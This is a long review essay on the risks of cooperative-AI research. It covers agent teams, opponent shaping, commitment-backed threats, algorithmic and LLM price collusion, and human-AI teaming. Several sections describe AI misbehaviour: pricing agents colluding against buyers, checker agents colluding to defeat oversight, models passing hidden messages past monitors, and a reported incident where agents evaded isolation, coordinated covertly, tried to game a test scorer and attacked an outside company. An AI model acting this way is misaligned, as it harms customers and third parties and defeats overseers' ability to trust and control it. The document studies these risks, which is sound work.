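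In the next two generations of the model, the team's average gain on the sixteen hard tasks fell to 6.0 and then 2.8 points, perhaps because the newest single agents already check more of their work. This trend is uncertain, because in an earlier part of the same study the median gain on ten of those tasks rose from 2.0 to 5.6 and then 8.4 points.

Teams of agents may be better suited to very long projects. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the team clearly beat a single agent on one task, had a lead within the noise on another, and lost on the third. On the task the team won, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files. Part of the team's advantage in long runs comes from each worker starting with an empty context. When Lyu and colleagues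 restarted a single agent with an empty context every three hours, it gained about as much as a new team working from the same code at equal cost.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied which parts of a job are worth delegating. On ProgramBench, teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Because the teams and single agents did not have equal budgets, this is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' results. A lead agent that used workers only for exploring and planning, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. A team with a strong lead and sixteen cheap planners scored within 1.4 points of a team of only strong models and cost 70% less.

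Letting the agents message each other while they worked did not improve scores, which stayed about the same with the two stronger models and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points with the weakest. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the workers' results anyway. Better communication between agents is one of the aims of cooperative AI, but the agents had little to gain from it on this task.

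Some evidence suggests that teams offer more than extra computing power. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its answers to four kinds of task until it had spent as much as a team. The extra spending improved its results on most tasks, but the paper concludes that it did not fully explain the team's advantage. The team's orchestrator could also choose helpers with different strengths, so the advantage may come partly from having several models available.

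### What teams add to acceleration

Teams of AI agents currently do little better on most coding tasks than a single agent with the same budget. Their advantage is larger when a job splits into independent parts, as in financial analysis, and perhaps on projects that take many hours.

But AI companies may care more about time than money. Lyu and colleagues also had agents write Python libraries from written specifications. After five minutes, the team's code passed 47.2% of the hidden tests and the single agent's passed 16.9%. By the end, the gap had narrowed to about 3 percentage points. The team had no early lead on ProgramBench, where nothing works until the parts are connected. Anthropic reports that running workers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A laboratory with plenty of computing power could reasonably pay three times as much to get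 an answer sooner.

Research that makes teams cheaper also matters, because a laboratory that can get nearly the same result for 70% less can spend the savings on more experiments. Even a study that finds teams disappointing may make AI systems more capable. For example, any developer can copy Lyu and colleagues' instruction to probe the original program.

But companies have strong reasons to do this research themselves. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code already let users start a team of agents with a one-sentence request, and Samway and Kim's studies came from groups that included researchers at Cohere and Google. An outside team would probably make such methods available only slightly sooner. Better models may also matter more than better teams. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

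### Agents with different principals

A lead agent can give orders to its workers but not to an agent that serves someone else, so cooperation with that agent has to be in each agent's interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* asks for research on ways to achieve this, including opponent shaping, commitments and contracts.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how they work. To get whole numbers, the table below doubles the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma and adds 1 to each, which doesn't change what the players prefer. Without some further arrangement, both defect and get 1.

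| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In opponent shaping, a learning agent accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. Let *a* be Ann's strategy, *b* Bob's strategy, and V(*a*, *b*) Ann's payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts *a* to increase V(*a*, *b*), as if Bob's strategy were fixed. A shaper instead tries to increase V(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*(*a*)), where Δ*b*(*a*) is the change Bob will make to his strategy after playing against *a*.

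Suppose they play many rounds, and Bob gradually learns to do whatever pays him more. Ann always defects after he defects, and cooperates with probability *p* after he cooperates. Bob then averages 3*p* if he always cooperates and 1 if he always defects, so he learns to cooperate if *p* is greater than one third. If Ann chooses *p* = 1, they both get 3.

But Ann can do better for herself by setting *p* = 0.4. Bob still learns to cooperate, because he gets 1.2 on average from cooperating and only 1 from defecting. Ann now gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6, so she has taught Bob to cooperate and kept almost all of the benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore describes opponent shaping as potentially dual-use. It is especially interested in methods that produce good outcomes when everyone adopts them and still work when some agents do not.

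*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) was the first study to try opponent shaping with language models. The researchers trained one agent to be a shaper, using a method that works through structured text prompts and needs no explicit model of how the other agent learns. They found that language-model agents could influence each other's learning through interaction alone. A shaper would therefore need only repeated contact with a rival that is still learning, not access to its code or training process. Many deployed models do not update their weights between conversations, which would limit shaping unless they learn in some other way, such as by keeping notes.

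A conditional commitment can produce cooperation without any learning. If Ann binds herself to cooperate exactly when Bob does, the outcome here improves from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The difficulty is making Bob believe her, because once he has cooperated she could get 4 by breaking her word.

Software agents may solve this problem more easily than people can. Schmidt Sciences suggests that an agent could delegate a decision to another agent whose code the other side can check. For example, Bob's agent could read a short program that will make Ann's move and confirm that it will cooperate if Bob's agent does. Bob's agent would also need to know that Ann can't replace the program at the last moment, which requires secure infrastructure as well as a capable agent.

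A contract changes the payoffs by agreement. For example, Ann and Bob could agree on a fine for defecting, which here would have to be more than 1. Someone has to detect violations and collect the fine. Unlike a commitment, which Ann can make alone, this contract needs Bob's consent.

### How the power to commit makes threats work

Suppose Ann demands 4 from Bob and threatens to damage his business if he refuses. If she carried out the threat, Bob would lose 6 and Ann would lose 1.

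| What happens | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | 4 | −4 |
| Bob refuses and Ann does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses and Ann carries out the threat | −1 | −6 |

If Ann cannot commit to carrying out her threat, Bob knows that doing so after he refuses would only make her worse off. He therefore refuses, and she does not carry it out.

Now suppose Ann can hand the decision to a program that will automatically cause the damage if Bob doesn't pay. Bob loses 4 if he pays and 6 if he doesn't, so he pays. Ann gains 4 without doing any damage, and an observer looking only for attacks would see nothing wrong.

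Ann uses the same ability to commit herself not to take advantage of Bob in the prisoner's dilemma, even when she would gain from it, and to hurt him in the threat, even when she would lose by it. A method that makes commitments more believable helps with both. If Bob thinks Ann will carry out the threat with probability *q*, he expects to lose 6*q* on average by refusing, so he gives in only when *q* is more than two thirds. Technology that raised *q* from 50% to 90% would make him give in to a threat he would otherwise have refused.

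Bob could protect himself by committing never to pay. If Ann learns of this before she makes her own commitment, she has no reason to threaten him. But if both commit without knowing what the other has done, the program carries out the threat and they lose a total of 7. Better commitment technology could therefore lead to a race to commit first, and to damage when both sides think they committed first.

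One way to separate the good use from the bad would be to allow only commitments that both parties accept. Bob would accept the commitment in the prisoner's dilemma but not the threat. Schmidt Sciences is especially interested in "mutually conditional commitments" and other approaches that might reduce the risks.

Ann could get around a simple consent rule by signing a contract with a third person, Carol, that obliges Ann to pay Carol 2 if Bob refuses and Ann doesn't carry out her threat. Ann would then lose 1 by carrying out the threat and 2 by dropping it, so the threat becomes credible. Ann and Carol both agreed to the contract, but Bob had no say. A safer system would have to consider everyone a contract affects, which is much harder than checking two signatures. A similar problem arises when sellers use a contract to keep prices high.

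### Whether the two kinds of work carry different risks

These examples suggest that team methods lead more directly to acceleration, through commercial use, while bargaining methods lead more directly to coercion. The evidence for the commercial route is fairly good, since companies sell products that use teams of agents and use such agents in their own research. It is less clear how much additional research on teams would add to acceleration, because much of the measured gain comes from extra computing power and companies would do much of the research anyway.

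The second half rests more on theory. The threat example shows that commitment can enable coercion, but not how often AI agents would make such threats or how often they would succeed. Experiments with language models have mostly measured milder forms of advantage. The best agents in the Concordia contest were especially good at persuasion, and the stronger model in Anthropic's marketplace got a better price for the same bicycle, but neither experiment involved threats backed by a commitment device.

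Bargaining methods could also have commercial value, which could bring in money for AI development. Companies will want agents that get good prices, and more reliable contracts could allow trades that nobody would risk today. But part of a better negotiator's gain is the other side's loss, and better bargaining doesn't directly help a laboratory run experiments. Any acceleration from bargaining methods would therefore be less direct than from team methods.

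Team methods can also help someone who wants to coerce others. Lyu and colleagues list searching for software vulnerabilities among the tasks that developers have given to teams of agents. Like the other tasks they list, it divides easily into parts and its results are easy to check. An extortionist could use a team to find a weakness in Bob's systems, then use a commitment device to convince him that she will exploit it unless he pays.

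## How cooperation among AI agents becomes collusion

Unlike extortion, which harms a party to the deal, collusion harms people outside it, such as the customers of two firms that agree to keep their prices high. Agents need no special skill to collude, because the same abilities let them keep up both useful and harmful agreements.

### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose Ann and Bob sell the same good, which costs each of them 1 per unit to make. Ten buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 3. They buy from whoever is cheaper, and split evenly between the sellers if the prices are equal.

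| Prices | Ann's profit | Bob's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Both charge 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ann charges just under 3, Bob charges 3 | almost 20 | 0 | almost 0 |

If the sellers meet only once, competition pushes the price down to about 1, because at any higher price each of them could win all ten buyers by charging slightly less. If they meet every week, Bob can charge 3 until Ann undercuts him, then charge 1 forever. Undercutting earns Ann almost 20 once and nothing later. Staying at 3 earns her 10 every week, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, where δ measures her patience, as before. So the high price holds when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or when δ is at least one half.

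The repeated prisoner's dilemma worked the same way, with a threshold of one third. In both cases Ann has to notice what Bob did, expect him to retaliate, and care enough about later rounds. Two fishing fleets trying to preserve a shared lake need the same abilities. But the fleets' restraint leaves more fish for everyone, whereas the sellers' entire gain from restraint, 20, comes from the buyers.

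Collusion is harder with more sellers. If *n* sellers share the profit of 20, each gets 20/*n* a week but could still get almost 20 by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. More patient agents could keep larger cartels together. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that agents which care more about future rewards cooperate better in repeated dilemmas, and they discuss patience as a disposition that designers might want to give AI agents. But in the market above, raising both sellers' δ from 0.4 to 0.6 would cost the buyers their entire gain.

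### Who is left out

Dafoe and colleagues list collusion and exclusion among the possible downsides of cooperative AI. Collusion, in their account, is cooperation that undermines a useful form of competition. Societies forbid students to share exam answers and firms to coordinate prices because competition rewards effort and brings out information. The concern with exclusion is that better cooperation helps those who take part, by definition, but may hurt everyone else. For example, reputation systems let strangers trade with confidence, including criminals on the dark web, and greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals.

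They still hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue mainly that cooperation benefits its participants directly, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that the benefits will often outweigh. They add that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players stay evenly matched if both take lessons. They also note that historically, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

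The example of the two sellers shows how the main argument can fail. Their gain equals the buyers' loss, and if the higher price drove some buyers away, the loss would be larger than the gain. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the ability to cooperate is "widely shared". Ten buyers who could act together might refuse to pay more than 2, and the sellers would have to bargain with them. But two sellers can organise more easily than ten thousand shoppers, and firms have more reason than shoppers to pay for a capable agent.

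Dafoe and colleagues also look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, which means sending messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. An agent can ignore such messages if listening would hurt it. This protects the listener but not third parties. Two sellers who profit from each other's messages have no reason to ignore them, so a skill that doesn't help agents coerce each other can still help them collude.

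Collusion among AI systems may also look very different from a human cartel. People usually distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues point out that this distinction may not hold for programs, that a simple pricing algorithm may not intend anything, and that existing laws may not apply to it. Their definition of collusion also covers agents that have compatible goals from the start but work together on something people don't want.

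### What pricing algorithms learn

The best-known experiment on algorithms that collude without instructions is by Calvano and colleagues (2020). They put two Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of how much it expects to earn in the long run from each action in each situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the round before, so there were 225 situations. After each round the algorithm updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

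new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The 0.95 corresponds to δ. The algorithms often picked prices at random at first, then less and less often as they learned.

In this market the competitive price is about 1.473, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.925. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which re-examines the experiment, measures collusion by where the average price falls between the two:

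collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one algorithm cut its price, the others also seemed to punish it with lower prices for several rounds before gradually raising them again, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

Economists disagree about what this proves. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments hold the price up, from "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues regard their result as genuine because of how the algorithms responded to price cuts. But other researchers have obtained high prices from algorithms that can't punish anyone, and Abada and Lambin attribute high prices to poor exploration. The distinction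 matters for cooperation research because genuine collusion uses a cooperative skill, so better cooperators would do more of it. Spurious collusion is a learning failure that better algorithms might correct.

The result is also fragile. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning algorithms that keep exploring enough do not collude, and there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that collusive prices can fall to competitive levels when algorithms face opponents they did not train with. The algorithms' slow learning was another reason to doubt the result would matter in practice, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster in the same kind of market.

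### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market for runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could not message each other, and neither knew that the other seller was a computer.

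Both agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In 21 runs, the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In another 21, they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the maximum. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

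Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer price cuts with cuts and increases with increases, as in a system of rewards and punishments. This is stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone, though the few mentions of price wars in the plans suggest that other considerations mattered too.

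The main runs used a model from 2023. Fish and colleagues have since obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, and the effect also persisted when the two agents differed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in model size did little to deter collusion, but a difference in patience undermined it. For example, if Bob is impatient, with a δ of only 0.2, charging 3 forever is worth 12.5 to him, so he would rather take almost 20 now. The choice of model can also matter a great deal. Two patient agents raised prices by 22% when both ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when both ran on GPT-5-mini.

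Instructions can also lower prices. Telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered the average price to 1.044, 29% below the study's benchmark. But the firm that writes the instructions profits from high prices, so a regulator would have to require such an instruction and check that other wording didn't cancel it out.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The larger rise where a station had only one rival is what one would expect from collusion, though we can't tell from margins alone how the algorithms set prices. Odd prices can also arise without collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted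 to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### How much of the blame falls on cooperation research

Nobody had trained these pricing agents to cooperate with each other. Each Q-learning algorithm learned only from its own profit. GPT-4 had learned to predict text and then to satisfy its users, and the instructions Fish and colleagues gave it did not suggest colluding or retaliating. Fish and colleagues do not determine what in its training led it to avoid price wars, but it may have learned this from business writing, which often warns against them.

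The most likely explanation is that an agent that is good at making money over many rounds will often discover collusion by itself. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu that found a similar pattern in human managers. Managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled ones charged less and got into more price wars. General progress in AI may therefore make agents better at colluding even if cooperation research stops.

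Cooperation research could still remove some of the obstacles to collusion. Collusion among Q-learning algorithms can break down when they face unfamiliar algorithms, but research that teaches agents to cooperate with many kinds of partner, which the Concordia contest rewarded, could make this less likely. Differences in patience undermine collusion among language models, and training all agents to be patient would remove those differences. Sellers that cannot communicate have to find a high price by trial and error, which better communication would make unnecessary. Progress on any of these problems would help agents manage a shared resource such as a lake, but it would also help them fix prices.

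We do not know how large this contribution would be, because none of the experiments above compared a model's prices with and without training in a cooperation method.

### When one AI system checks another

Price-fixing costs customers money, and collusion could also defeat the methods developers use to keep AI systems safe. Hammond and colleagues note that many of these methods depend on AI systems not cooperating. In adversarial training, for example, one system searches for situations where another misbehaves. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people supervise work they could not check alone.

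These methods work because each system does its job without deferring to the other. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the flaws in a program. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. If the second checker always repeats the first's verdict, the pair misses 10%, and if both always approve what the agent that wrote the program submits, they miss every flaw.

Agents that repeatedly check each other's work face the same choice as the two sellers. Suppose each agent gets 1 a round by handing in careless work that the other approves. An agent that reports the other gets 2 once, but nothing more, because the other then reports all of its careless work. Staying silent is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is at least 0.5. A developer could raise the reward for reporting to 10, which raises the threshold for δ to 0.9, or make sure that the same two agents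 never meet again.

Separating the agents may not be enough if they are copies of the same model, as they often will be. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument by some decision theorists that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. Such an agent might cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without any promise, message or fear of retaliation. If one copy were checking another, both could stay silent for the same reason. Using a different model as the checker would weaken this reason for silence, though current models may not act on it in real work.

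People could also read the agents' stated reasoning. This helped Fish and colleagues find the worry about price wars, but Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, conclude that it isn't a sufficient safeguard. They tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and measured separately whether a model reported its intentions accurately and whether its stated reasoning matched how it set prices. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intent, but its stated reasoning did not match its pricing. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. Hammond and colleagues note that language models have passed hidden messages to each other while an equally capable overseer monitored them, and that more powerful models did so more successfully.

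### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got around a rule meant to isolate them from each other, and did so on a large scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

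The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

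Some of their cooperation was sophisticated. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of them. Agents agreed on signals for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and later began signing messages to prevent impersonation. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. It believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

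This contrasts sharply with the simulation by Yadav and colleagues, in which o3 mostly failed to share information even though it lost nothing by sending it. But the agents on the message board cooperated badly at times. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others complained that someone had overwritten their work. The group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

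The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret code that each task required, but they did not use it because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have had full marks at once. They shared what they knew very efficiently, but no agent on the board corrected this belief, which was the reason for the whole project.

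The incident counts as collusion because the agents defeated the rule that was supposed to isolate them and harmed an outside company. It had little in common with price-fixing, though. About 95% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and many had the same goal. They very rarely traded favours explicitly. The incident is therefore weak evidence of whether agents of rival companies, with conflicting interests, would conspire.

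The attack complicates the idea that team methods lead mainly to acceleration and bargaining methods mainly to coercion. The agents used the skills of a good team, such as dividing up work, following a coordinator and putting the group first. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. If that explanation is right, training that makes agents better teammates also made them readier to join an attack. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly took part.

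Another explanation is that cooperation was useful. An agent with an impossible task gains from any help, and copies of one model understand each other easily. But this doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chances for the others. Giving the same test to versions of the model with and without the teamwork training could separate the two explanations.

The investigation also ran into the oversight problem it was studying. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to mention that an action was plainly malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

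### Research against collusion

Preventing AI agents from colluding requires understanding how they do it, and studying that is itself research on cooperation among AI agents. The pricing studies, for example, use the same games and kinds of agents as research that tries to make cooperation succeed. The finding that differences in patience undermine collusion is also a finding about how cooperation breaks down.

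Other projects try to detect or prevent collusion, which is among the work the Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Collusion* that it would like to fund. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing groups of agents for collusion when they are supposed to cooperate on something else. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks for ways to reduce collusion among language-model sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies public rules for governing such agents. It starts from an earlier experiment in which language models acting as firms divided a market by each specialising in certain goods, without communicating directly.

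A remedy that works in one market may fail in another. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which restricting sellers to a coarser set of prices could obstruct collusion. In the market with ten buyers, the same restriction would make collusion easier. If Ann could charge only whole numbers, she would have to drop her price from 3 to 2 to undercut Bob. She would sell ten units at a profit of 1 each and earn 10, the same as she earns at the high price. She would gain nothing by undercutting, however impatient she was.

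Research on remedies for collusion can also help colluders. If a paper shows which conditions prevent collusion, sellers learn which conditions to avoid, and if a detector is published, they can practise against it. But the people who run a marketplace or a safety test usually control its rules, such as which agents meet and which messages they can send, and the agents have to work within those rules. Knowing how the rules affect collusion should therefore help defenders more than colluders, provided that the rules hold, which they did not in the Hugging Face incident.

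Some companies also have more reason than others to study collusion. A seller gains from an agent that earns more and has little reason to check whether the agent is colluding. AI developers have a stronger interest in knowing whether they can trust their safety checks, but they also want agents that work well in teams. Hammond and colleagues found few studies on detecting collusion among language models and even fewer proposals for preventing it, mostly in narrow economic settings. A funder who avoided all research on cooperation among AI agents would give up much of this neglected work, while companies kept training their agents to cooperate.

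## Teams of humans and AI systems

An AI system can work easily with copies of itself, but working with a person is harder because people reason differently and rarely spell out everything they want. Suppose Ann asks a coding assistant to make a program run faster. The assistant has to infer her full goal, which probably includes keeping the program's results the same. It has to predict her next steps so that it doesn't rewrite a file she is about to edit. It also has to know when to ask her or let her decide, such as before it deletes data that another program might need.

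### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a mathematical model of this relationship, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. In each round, a human and a robot observe the state of the world, *s*, and choose actions, *h* and *r*. Both then receive the same reward,

U(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ),

where θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both try to maximise the total reward over all rounds, so this is a common-interest setting in which one side lacks information.

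Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the model with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to Ann and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Ann makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so Ann slightly prefers staples.

| Ann makes | Value to Ann | The robot then makes | Value to Ann | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
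| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If Ann made two staples, as she would if she were working alone, the robot would learn only that θ is below one half. It would act on the average of those values, which is much lower than 0.49, and make only staples. Ann gives up 0.02 herself to get the robot to make a mixture worth 4.1 more to her. Nobody has to tell Ann to teach or the robot to learn, because both gain from it.

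The example also shows when the robot should ask Ann about θ. Without having watched her, the robot would consider every value of θ equally likely, and its best choice would be to make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. If it could learn θ exactly by asking, it would usually choose better, and the result would be worth 67.8 on average. A question is therefore worthwhile if the burden of answering it, measured on the same scale, is less than the difference of 17.8. But once Ann has made two staples, the robot would make 90 staples after almost any answer, so a question would only waste her time.

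Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its own current beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve, but researchers still managed only versions with about ten possible goals or fewer until *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the model to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. The optimal solution assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which users of real assistants don't do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a later version of the model, the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

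### Experiments in a simulated kitchen

An AI partner can fail even when it knows the goal, because it expects the person to act differently from how they actually do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a plate. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward.

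At the time, many of the strongest game-playing systems had learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the system, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, and another with a model that imitated recordings of human players. Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

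The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, so they stood waiting beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the difference between the agents was smaller than in simulations.

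Recording human games is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without using any recordings. They first trained 32 partners separately through self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, half trained and fully trained. The new agent then learned to play with all 96 versions. Training the partners separately gave them different habits, and the early versions stood in for people who were still learning the game.

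In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of people, and the participants preferred it as a partner. Without the early versions, average deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

However, this method requires a known and fixed reward, so it does not address the problem that assistance games are about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case in which a person wanted to cook tomato soup, but an agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

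Later agents did better in some respects. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen, and one agent produced a higher average score than an expert human partner did. *CooT* (2025) still used the game and had people play with seven agents.

These experiments probably did little to speed up AI progress in general. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and none of the agents could do anything else. Progress with language models applies more widely, because an assistant that understands people better is useful for almost any task.

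### Whether a team beats its better member

A person and an AI system can work together smoothly and still do worse than one of them would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

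Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

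In both the 2024 and 2026 analyses, AI helped people do better on average, but the team did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 95% interval for the difference between the team and the better of the two ran from −0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and from −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026.

Two tasks from one study show how this can happen. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When they identified birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. The person made the final decision in almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. Across that analysis, teams gained 0.46 over their better member when the person was stronger and lost 0.54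 when the AI system was stronger.

If this pattern holds, more teams will do worse than their AI member would alone as AI systems improve. The type of task also matters. Teams in the 2024 analysis lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creative work such as writing, though the gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory because the studies differed in many other ways.

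The newer analysis has other weaknesses. Only 171 of its effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the AI agents. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish and may include little evidence about the newest models.

Research on teaming could improve AI-assisted performance by helping a team do as well as its better member would alone. But when the AI system is the better member, a company can get the same result more cheaply by leaving the person out. In that case, better teamwork is most valuable where a person has to stay involved for legal or safety reasons.

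### Coding activity and finished software

Programmers are an obvious market for better AI partners. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

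The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with enough active months to compare, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers also compared developers with their own earlier output.

| Comparison | Pull requests in April 2026 relative to before |
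|---|---|
| Average per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for monthly changes that affected everyone | 1.46 times |

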